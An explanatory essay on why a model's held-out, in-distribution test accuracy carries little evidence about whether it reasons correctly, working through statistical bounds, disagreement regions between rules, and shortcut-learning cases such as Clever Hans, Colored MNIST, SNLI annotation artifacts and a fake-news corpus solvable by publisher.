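# Why in-distribution test accuracy carries little evidence about whether a model reasons correctly

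## What does a held-out test measure, and what would it mean to reason correctly?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns how to answer questions from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. The standard way to judge a model is to test it on examples that its developers kept out of training and count the share it gets right. If those examples come from the same source as the training examples, that share is the model's in-distribution test accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 published tests of AI systems, describes how people treat scores as summaries of abilities such as reasoning, and how those summaries influence which systems organisations adopt and what researchers work on next.

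A high score on a held-out test may not show that a model reasons correctly. The model may reach right answers by a method that has little to do with the task, and that method can keep working as long as the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

### How a held-out test works

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to test new methods. The model's task is to name the digit in each image. Developers train it on 60,000 images labelled with the correct digits (the training set), using a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The other 10,000 images form the held-out test set, which developers use only after training and without correcting the model's answers. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about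 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses the nearest neighbour method to show why some images should be held back for testing. The method stores every training example and gives any new input the label of the most similar stored example. The closest match to a stored example is that example itself, so the method makes no mistakes on its training set, however badly it does on other inputs. Its training accuracy is therefore no evidence of how well it labels new inputs, which a held-out test does measure. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, as long as they use the test set to rank the models.

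The held-out images represent all the other images the model might be given. Statisticians describe this wider set with a distribution, which can be pictured as a source that produces some kinds of examples often and others rarely or never. Each example is a pair of an input and its right answer. An upright 7 in ordinary handwriting is common in MNIST's distribution. A 7 in white chalk on a brick wall has a probability of roughly zero, though any child could read it. Sampling is independent when each example is a separate draw, so that one draw carries no information about the next. When the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples, statisticians call them "independent and identically distributed", so many authors call an in-distribution test an "i.i.d. test". In the textbook setting that Seldin describes, the distribution is unknown, but the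 theory assumes that it stays the same between training and use.

### What the score guarantees

Let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it gets a fresh example from the distribution right. Nobody can observe p. What one can observe is the measured accuracy on n test examples, and the question is how far the two can differ. Score each test answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The measured accuracy is then the average of n flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of this kind, puts the chance that the average strays from p by t or more at no higher than 2e^(−2nt²). Set that expression equal to a small number δ, the risk one is willing to run, and solve for t. With probability at least 1−δ, the measured accuracy lies within

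√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true accuracy on that distribution.

MNIST's test set has 10,000 examples, so n is 10,000. With δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many examples. The 95% means that if we repeatedly drew test sets of 10,000 examples, at least 95% of them would give a score within 1.4 points of the true accuracy.

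*Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes statistical tests for whether a system understands a subject, notes that Hoeffding's inequality becomes extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, showing that a system gives ridiculous answers with probability below 0.00052 takes fewer than 10,000 samples with the Chernoff bound, which is sharper. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes more than five million, even if none of the sampled answers is ridiculous.

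The proof of the inequality multiplies together a separate term for each example. Seldin stresses that this step fails if the examples are not independent, and that for some dependent samples the average never converges to the true value. Ten thousand scans from fifty patients therefore do not count as ten thousand independent examples. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes a related point about cross-validation, in which researchers split one dataset into parts and test on each part in turn. The training sets overlap, so the results depend on one another, and adding more rounds does not necessarily add evidence.

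The guarantee also no longer holds once the test set has helped to choose the model. Seldin imagines a developer who tests a nearest-neighbour model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, sees it do better on the same test set and keeps it. The network's score is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the developer chose the network for that score. Under statistical rules, test sets should be locked in a vault, as Hardt puts it, but practitioners reused them. The resulting bias can be small in practice. In competitions on the platform Kaggle, entrants check their progress against one held-out set, and a second, unused set decides the final ranking. More than a hundred of these competitions show little sign of substantial bias.

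An in-distribution test on a million fresh, independently drawn examples measures a model's true accuracy on that distribution to within 0.14 percentage points. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the same kind of bound for trained neural networks by treating the finished network as one fixed classifier and looking only at its errors on independent examples. The formula uses only whether each answer is right or wrong on examples from one distribution, and leaves out the network's size, how it was trained and how it gets from image to answer.

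### Three claims that people rest on a score

A high score turns up in support of at least three different claims:

1. The model will do about as well on more examples of the same kind.
2. The model gives the right answer on every valid input.
3. The model gets its answers by a valid process.

Hoeffding's inequality backs the claim about more examples of the same kind, and it goes no further.

A valid input is any input for which the task has a right answer, whether or not the test's source ever produces it. If the task is addition, two forty-digit numbers are a valid input, even if every sum in the test had three digits. Accuracy weights each input by its probability under the distribution, so an input with probability zero has no effect on it. A model could therefore have a true accuracy of 100% on three-digit sums and get every longer sum wrong. More test examples from the same source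 would not reveal these errors, since none of them would be longer.

A process is valid if its steps support the answer, as carrying digits from column to column supports the answer to a sum. Saying that a model uses a valid process is a claim about how the model works, and right answers are at best indirect evidence for it.

"Reasons correctly" can mean either that a model is right on every valid input or that its process is valid. People confuse the two because they go together in the cases we know best, but a model can have either one without the other. A program that stored the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers would be right on every valid input of that task without doing any multiplication. A program that counts the days between two dates month by month could follow a valid process but be wrong about every span that runs from January to March of 1900, because it has wrongly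 stored 1900 as a leap year.

How much the difference matters depends on the task. For someone who only ever needs products of two-digit numbers, the stored table is as good as arithmetic and probably faster. But most tasks people care about have far too many valid inputs to store or check. In those tasks, people usually trust a system on untried inputs because of what they believe about its process, for example that it carries digits correctly and so should handle longer numbers. This is why even people who say they care only about results keep asking about process.

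Psychologists have long dealt with a version of this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, and traces its formal study to tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. The paper considers construct validity key when a test targets an abstract ability like "reasoning". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that few tests of AI systems, if any, have been validated in this way. If two reasoning tests rank the same models differently, one of them may be bad, or the two may rest on different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning, and the rankings alone can't show which. In some cases, tests that shared only a score format or a task structure agreed with each other more than tests that were supposed to measure the same thing, so a reasoning score may partly reflect the test's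 format or structure.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its scientific meaning from a theory that ties it to other abilities and to tests of them, and that researchers who ascribe reasoning to language models should provide such a theory. Perhaps they should, but even without a full theory, we can clear up much of the confusion by distinguishing between a good score, right answers on every input, and a valid process.

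### The intended rule and the shortcut

Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in 1904, is the best-known case of reaching right answers by the wrong method. He tapped out answers to sums and reading questions with a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports that with number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did, because he was watching for a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head.

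Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a very simple machine version of this. They made 4,000 training images, each showing either a star or a moon on a blank canvas, with half of each. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a small, standard neural network to identify the shape. It classified every training image correctly and also did well on new images of the same kind.

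At least three rules would perform that well: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the stars are bigger than the moons), or by location. All three give the right answer on the training images and on any held-out images from the same source, so the preference for shape comes from the people who set the task, not from the data.

The intended rule is the way of getting from input to answer that the test's designers meant to measure, which here is shape. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test's distribution but fails on other valid inputs where the intended rule succeeds. Counting pixels fails on a small star, and going by location fails on a star in the top left, so both are shortcuts. The complete table of products is not a shortcut, because it never fails on a valid input, even though it isn't the method a teacher of multiplication has in mind. Finding no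 shortcut is therefore a weaker result than finding a valid process.

To find out which rule the network had learned, Geirhos and colleagues needed images on which the rules disagree. They made 2,000 new images, again half stars and half moons, and let each shape fall anywhere on the canvas. This is an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different distribution but keeps the task the same. The task has to stay the same so that there are still right answers to test against. Geirhos and colleagues point out that one could train a model on photographs and test it on white noise, which is a different distribution but has no right answers.

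The network's accuracy, which had been excellent on the ordinary held-out test, fell to 51.0%. A rule based only on location should score about that, since a star placed at random lands in one of the "star" quarters about half the time. The network had learned where stars appear and, as far as the test could show, nothing usable about what they look like.

The same experiment included a second, convolutional network, whose design keeps it from using location in this way. It scored 100% on both the training images and the scattered ones. It may have learned shape, but a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%, because the experiment changed only the position of the shapes and the stars were still bigger than the moons. Ruling out pixel counting would require images in which the sizes vary too. The in-distribution test could not rule out even location. Networks that use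 shape, pixel count or location would all pass it, so a pass is about equally probable whichever rule the network has learned.

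## Why can such a test not tell the intended rule from a shortcut?

The star-and-moon network could pass its held-out test by using location instead of shape, because both gave the same answer on every test image. How well a test can distinguish two rules depends on how often they give different answers on its examples.

The disagreement region of two rules for a task is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. The probability that a fresh example from the test distribution falls in this region is written ε (epsilon). For the shape and location rules, ε is 0 on the ordinary star-and-moon images and about 0.5 on the scattered images.

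### Two rules' accuracies differ by at most ε

The proof takes two lines:

1. Outside the disagreement region the two rules give the same answer, so they are right together or wrong together and neither gains on the other.
2. Inside it, the most one rule can gain is to be right every time while the other is always wrong, and the region has probability ε. So |accuracy of rule 1 − accuracy of rule 2| ≤ ε.

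This is a form of the triangle inequality for classification error. One classifier's error rate is at most another's plus the rate at which the two disagree. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a paper on how much worse text-analysis programs get on new kinds of text, uses it in the form R(h) ≤ R(h, h′) + R(h′).

If one star-or-moon image in a thousand had its shape in the wrong quarter, the shape rule would be right 100% of the time and the location rule 99.9%.

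Two rules can have equal scores without being nearly the same, even on the test's own distribution. For example, if each rule is right 95% of the time and they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 10% of inputs in a task with two possible answers.

### When ε is zero, more examples do not help

*A2RBench* (2026), a method for generating tests of abstract reasoning, gives an example in which a model receives the list [5, 6] and correctly answers [10, 12]. The model may have doubled every element, multiplied the first element by 2 and then the second by 2, or applied a complicated polynomial fitted to earlier examples. If every list in the test has two elements, the first two rules always give the same answer. A list of three would distinguish them, because the second rule doesn't cover a third element.

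Testing the model on a million more two-element lists would not distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. The proof covers any procedure that examines any number of a model's answers and then declares either "intended rule" or "shortcut". If ε is 0, both kinds of model produce the same answers, so the procedure declares "shortcut" with the same probability q in both cases. It is therefore wrong with probability q when the model follows the intended rule and with probability 1 − q when the model follows the shortcut. These error rates add up to 1 at any sample size, as they would if the procedure tossed a coin without looking at the answers.

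Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study a case from materials science where the inputs missing from the data are the ones people care about. Researchers have measured many materials that contain element A or element B, but none that contains both. If x_A and x_B are the amounts of each, the product x_A·x_B is zero for every material measured so far, so adding any multiple of it to a formula that fits the data gives a formula that fits exactly as well. The two formulas disagree about every material that contains both elements, and measuring more materials with only one of them does not reduce the uncertainty about the multiple.

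Agreement among several trained models doesn't show that they are right, because models with the same built-in preferences can all make the same mistake. On real materials data, Sevi and Laulainen found that disagreement among models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements would be hard to predict. Measuring materials that contain both elements does work, and a few measurements can be enough. If r unknown terms describe the missing part, m well-chosen joint measurements reduce the average squared error in proportion to r/m. Sevi and Laulainen used six such terms for their catalyst data.

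Tests of language models have the same limit, although they often record more than right and wrong answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and its test loss measures how well these probabilities fit held-out text. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. When the researchers gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", it still made the counts match 43.7% of the time.

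They also trained two more models, one with extra data that encouraged matching counts on such prompts and one with extra data that discouraged it. All three reached the same test loss but matched the counts at very different rates. The forbidden prompts have probability zero in the training distribution, so the loss does not depend on what a model does with them. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training procedure to favour some rules over others.

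Other standard measures have the same limitation. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) shows that neither good calibration (stated confidence that matches how often the model is right) nor robustness guarantees that two models used as measuring instruments measure the same quantity.

### When ε is small, a test can easily miss the region

In most real datasets, ε is probably small but not zero. Each independent test example falls outside the disagreement region with probability 1 − ε, so all n examples in a test fall outside it with probability (1 − ε)^n. If one shape in a thousand is misplaced in the star-and-moon source, then ε = 0.001, and for a test of 1,000 images this probability is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. More than a third of such tests therefore contain no image on which shape and location disagree, and on those tests the two rules get identical scores.

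Tests that do contain a misplaced shape usually contain one or two. The location rule's accuracy then drops by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which most people would attribute to chance. A test needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one misplaced shape, or about 30,000 if ε is 0.0001.

The test's inability to tell the two rules apart hardly matters if later inputs come from the same source. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026), which studies models that pick up a task from a few examples, calculates the probability that a rival rule agrees with the right one on all n examples and then fails on the next input. This probability is roughly ε(1 − ε)^n, where ε is the chance that an input falls in the region where the rules disagree. With n = 1,000, it never exceeds about 0.0004, whatever ε is, because the test would have included inputs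 from a large region and later inputs rarely fall in a small one. A shortcut causes frequent errors when the model moves to a source where inputs often fall in that region, as they did with the scattered stars.

Noise makes small differences even harder to detect. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the curve sin(x) with a polynomial that stays within about 1% of it between −π and π and shoots away from it further out. Without noise, measurements inside that window could in principle separate the two. With noise, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure, including a comparison of held-out error, can promise to pick the true curve with a probability above

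Φ( √n · d / 2σ ),

where n is the number of measurements inside the window, d is the typical gap between the curves there, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 1,000 measurements and a gap one hundredth the size of the noise, the limit is 56%, barely better than a coin toss. They also show that the same formula gives the success rate of the best test outside the window, where the gap is larger. A single measurement at a point where the curves are four times the noise apart picks the right one 98% of the time.

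### How much evidence a score carries

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis holds, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis holds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Suppose that a model gets 950 of 1,000 test items right. One hypothesis is that it uses the intended rule, with occasional slips, and is right 95.5% of the time. The other is that it uses a shortcut and is right 95.0% of the time. If the items are independent, the ratio is

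(0.955 / 0.950)^950 × (0.045 / 0.050)^50 ≈ 146 × 0.0052 ≈ 0.75.

This is extremely weak evidence, and it favours the shortcut. If the model had got 955 right, exactly as the intended-rule hypothesis predicts, the ratio would have been only 1.3.

Suppose the intended-rule hypothesis predicts a right answer on one item, such as a star in the top left, with 95% probability, and the shortcut hypothesis predicts it with 5%. A right answer then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. With ordinary items, where the two probabilities are 95.5% and 95.0%, it would typically take about 10,800 items to reach the same ratio, even if the intended-rule hypothesis were true. This calculation also assumes we know to within half a point how accurate a model with the intended rule should be, which we almost never do.

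Evidence therefore comes from items on which the hypotheses predict different answers. The test may already contain such items, but the average can hide their effect. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 items are of this kind, and that the intended rule predicts 95% accuracy on them while the shortcut predicts 5%. If both predict 95% on the other 995, the expected totals are 950 and 945.5 right answers, a gap smaller than the ordinary scatter of about seven. But if someone checks the five items separately and finds that the model got them all right, each item favors the intended rule by a factor of 19, and together they favor it by a factor of about 2.5 million. Worst-group accuracy, which scores subgroups separately, and contrast sets, which compare an example with small edits of it, can both reveal differences that the average hides.

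We can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent under each hypothesis. This means that once we assume a hypothesis, learning that the model got one item right doesn't change the probability that it gets the next one right. Questions about the same passage usually aren't independent, and neither are translations of the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the margin of error by cluster of related questions. If the answers in a cluster are always all right or all wrong, the whole cluster counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, each question counts as one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes such data with a statistical model in which accuracy on each cluster varies around the overall accuracy. The more it varies, the less evidence each extra question in a cluster adds.

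Paraphrases raise the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Even independently drawn items can fail the condition. Suppose the 5% in the example is a 1-in-20 chance that the model uses some other shortcut, which happens to work on all five special items. That shortcut would explain all five right answers, so together they give a ratio of no more than 19. A higher ratio would require items on which the other shortcut also fails.

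### A higher score can favour the shortcut

So far the shortcut has scored as well as the intended rule or slightly worse, but it can also score better. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) shows this with Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits made in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%, so that a quarter of the labels no longer fit the digit.
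3. Colour each image red or green. The colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training set, in 90% in a second training set, and in only 10% in the test set.

The intended rule is to classify each image by the digit's shape. Because of the flipped labels, a model that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time, averaged over the two training sets. The shortcut therefore scores ten points higher than the intended rule on new images from the same two sources.

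Here ε is large. Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of images, so an in-distribution score can easily separate the two rules. On 10,000 images, a score of 85% would be more than 20 standard deviations above the accuracy that shape alone can achieve, which is overwhelming evidence against a pure shape rule. Anyone who takes a higher score as a sign of better reasoning will draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

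A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% on the training images but only 17.1% on the test set with the reversed colours, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The 87.4% may partly reflect memorised images. A network that saw only grey versions reached 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test set.

The reversal depends on the flipped labels. With clean labels, shape would score 100% and colour no more than 90%, so the intended rule would score higher. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the share of wrong labels in their own version of Colored MNIST, using networks that had fitted every training label. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better in distribution also tended to do better on images with a weaker link between colour and label, but when many were wrong, they tended to do worse on those images.

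We also can't tell from the numbers that shape is the intended rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a run in which colour is the reliable clue and the digit is the unreliable one, and the problem has the same structure. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, notes that two causal models can produce the same training distribution and still disagree about every example on which the clues conflict. With two possible labels, any answer to such an example is right under one model and wrong under the other, so a classifier's accuracies on these examples under the two models add up to 100%.

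The right clue also depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that it makes sense to recognise birds by shape, while colour can be a sensible clue for traffic signs. They conclude that in-distribution accuracy can't be used to choose models for other data without further assumptions.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gets some of the missing information from the two training sets. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one and 90% in the other, and the paper's training method penalises a model for relying on a clue whose strength differs between the sets. The resulting network scored 66.9% when the link between colour and label was reversed. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* finds that the practical version of this method can miss the stable clue even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary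 training.

### What a high score does rule out

A high score still excludes guessing and many shortcuts. If a task has two equally common answers, a guessing model has less than a 1 in 10^175 chance of getting 950 of 1,000 right. The score also excludes any shortcut whose error rate on the test's distribution exceeds the model's observed error rate by more than sampling error. With 1,000 items, the margin at 95% confidence is 4.3 points, so a score of 95% excludes any rule that is right less than 90.7% of the time. With 100,000 items, the margin is 0.43 points and the cut-off is about 94.6%. If location had predicted the shape in only 85% of the star-and-moon images, a score of 99% would have shown that the network was using something besides location, though it might still have been combining location with size.

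A high score can be real progress because it can rule out guessing and weak shortcuts. For example, before the test we might give the intended rule a probability of 20%, a shortcut that scores equally well 20%, and guessing and weak shortcuts the remaining 60%. If a high score rules out guessing and weak shortcuts, the probability of the intended rule rises to 50%. Further scores on data from the same source can't change that 50%, because the remaining shortcut predicts the same results as the intended rule.

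How probable the intended rule is at that point depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds between the two hypotheses before the test. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. For the worked example, with only the intended rule and one strong shortcut in the running, this gives:

| Probability of the intended rule beforehand | After 950 of 1,000 right (ratio 0.75) | After one right answer on a star in the top left (ratio 19) |
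|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 68% |
| 50% | 43% | 95% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |

If two people disagree about whether a model learned the intended rule or a shortcut, its results on the 1,000-item test will barely reduce their disagreement. Seeing its answer to one item where the rule and the shortcut give different answers would bring them much closer to agreement.

Prior odds have to come from outside the test. For example, the second star-and-moon network's convolutional design keeps it from using location, so someone who knows this can give a location rule low odds before seeing any score. Knowing which rules training tends to find also helps in setting the odds.

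A learner can also be right because it prefers the correct rule, even if its evidence doesn't exclude the alternatives. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with rules that assign 0 or 1 to every whole number. One rule assigns 0 to every number, and the others each assign 1 to a single number and 0 to the rest. If "always 0" is the true rule, a learner that tries it first is right immediately, but however many numbers it checks, infinitely many other rules still fit everything it has seen.

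Prior odds also explain why we can trust exams for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Exam writers choose questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding can answer correctly. The same exam is valid for a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

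Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models, which correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to write or edit an example of it.

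## Where do shortcuts come from, and can better data remove them?

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends partly on whether that shortcut works on its training data. Many shortcuts work because of how people collected the data, so more careful collection might remove them.

### Habits of the people who write the examples

In natural language inference, a model is given one sentence, the premise, and has to decide whether another sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). SNLI is a widely used dataset of such pairs. Paid online workers were shown a photo caption as the premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind.

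The right label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

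The clues come from workers' habits. To write something that had to be true, workers made the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a detail, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or described people as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the original photos show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which showed workers an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

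Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that received both sentences. They divided the test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used exactly the same clues as the classifier would have scored zero on the hard examples, so this one had learned much more. Some of the gap may also have arisen because certain inferences, such as "a dog is an animal", are easy even for someone who reads both sentences. Still, someone who saw only the overall score would not know that accuracy was about 14 points lower where the clues suggested the wrong answer.

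Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If we remove every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

### Why more data does not shrink a bias

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave this kind of bias a mathematical form. They start from a strong assumption about language tasks, which is that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means

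p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every feature i,

where y is the label and x_i is 1 if the feature is present. They use the name competency problem for any task that meets this condition. Their reason is that context can reverse what a word contributes. A review can contain "amazing" and be negative, because of a "not" or because the writer is being sarcastic, and a competent reader takes that into account.

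The next step is a simple model of biased collection. Suppose that in an unbiased source, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive. Someone draws reviews from this source to build a dataset and keeps all the positive ones. When a negative review contains "amazing", they reject it with probability r and draw another. For every positive review with the word that they keep, they keep 1 − r negative ones on average. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is therefore

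p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This share is 0.5 with no rejection and 1 if the collector rejects every negative review with the word. If the collector rejects one in five (r = 0.2), the share is 1/1.8, or about 0.556. Gardner and colleagues consider this procedure a reasonable first approximation of what various human biases do to the data, not a literal description of how people build datasets.

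The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so the expected share of positive reviews among those with the word is 55.6% whether the dataset has 100 of them or 10,000. The random scatter around this figure does change, falling from about 5 percentage points to 0.5. The gap from 50% is about 1 standard error with 100 reviews and 11 with 10,000. More data from the same process therefore makes the bias easier to detect without making it smaller, and gives a learning algorithm a more reliable clue. Held-out examples have the same bias, so using it raises a model's score on an in-distribution test.

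A word that predicts the label correctly 55.6% of the time is a poor shortcut on its own, but a dataset can have thousands of them. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, using a strict threshold to account for the number of tests, and found far more words with a detectable link to a label than earlier studies had. Many were common words with slight biases, such as "for" and "to" in neutral examples and "there" and "near" in entailed ones.

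Gardner and colleagues also checked whether a trained model had picked up these slight biases, by giving it a single word and leaving the rest of the input empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. A model trained on SNLI gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words than for the weakly linked ones. The differences for contradiction and neutral were 12.5 and 7.9 points. On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, which fits the theory, although that test also used a different model. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the models may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

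Hiring more annotators helps with habits that differ from person to person, because these tend to cancel out, but not with habits that everyone shares, such as those picked up from the same example in the instructions. Another option is to edit existing examples, which works in theory if about half of the edits change the correct label.

### Some correlations are worth keeping

Gardner and colleagues treat every link between a single word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these links are not all alike. If restaurant reviewers mostly like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link with "pizza" would disappear among reviewers with different tastes, while the link with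 "amazing" would hold almost anywhere because it comes from the word's meaning.

Eisenstein also shows that such links do not need biased annotators. He builds a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment, three conditions have to hold:

- People like every subject equally often.
- Negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences.
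- Half of all sentences contain a negation.

People say that the food was delicious much more often than they say it wasn't disappointing, so "delicious" predicts a positive review in any ordinary sample. A richer language would have to meet many more conditions for its words to be statistically balanced across positive and negative reviews. Even if it met them all, changing the adjective would still reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so statistical balance does not show which words matter. Eisenstein concludes that we need knowledge of the subject to tell a harmful correlation from a harmless one. For example, we know that the names of the actors in a film shouldn't decide whether a review is positive.

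I think much of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish a correlation, which is a property of data, from a shortcut, which is a rule that a model follows.

A rule that labels any text containing "amazing" as positive is a shortcut, because it fails on "hardly amazing". A model that correctly combines the word with its context uses the same correlation without taking a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues are right that a test should include sentences on which the rule and the model give different answers, but that doesn't mean the training data has to be free of the correlation.

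Removing all such correlations may not be possible. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because that phrase contains "very good".

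We could also balance pairs of words, so that each pair appears equally often with both labels. In this example, that would leave nothing to learn, because the pairs determine the right answer. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document removes all the information in any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the rest of the information. They also argue that some defaults are useful even though they sometimes fail. For example, someone who asks who the US president is, without naming a year or a television series, usually wants the current one.

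They do accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve results on other data. *When More is Less* (2023) finds similarly mixed results in medicine. When researchers pool data from two hospitals and a disease is more common at one of them, a model can use signs of which hospital a case came from to predict the disease. Equalising the disease's prevalence across the two hospitals' data often improved performance on the worst-served group of patients, but not always. One reason is that equalising discards data, and it helped more consistently when the comparison kept the amount of data fixed.

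### A fake-news corpus that a model can solve by publisher

Sometimes the shortcut comes from the choice of sources, and cleaning the data won't remove it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of about 45,000 news articles on which models routinely score above 98%. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

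One crude giveaway was the subject label on each article. No label appears in both classes, so a classifier that received only the label made no mistakes. Another was the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Verma reports most results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses fake articles or flags real ones. Without the subject labels, a simple linear classifier had an F1 of 0.994. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered this only to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left an F1 of 0.926. The classifier was using a general difference in style. The word "said" and the names of weekdays suggested a real article, while "video" and "getty" (from photo credits) suggested a fake one.

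Every Reuters article in the collection is true. A rule that recognises the publisher and a rule that checks the facts therefore give the same answer on every article, and ε is zero for these two rules.

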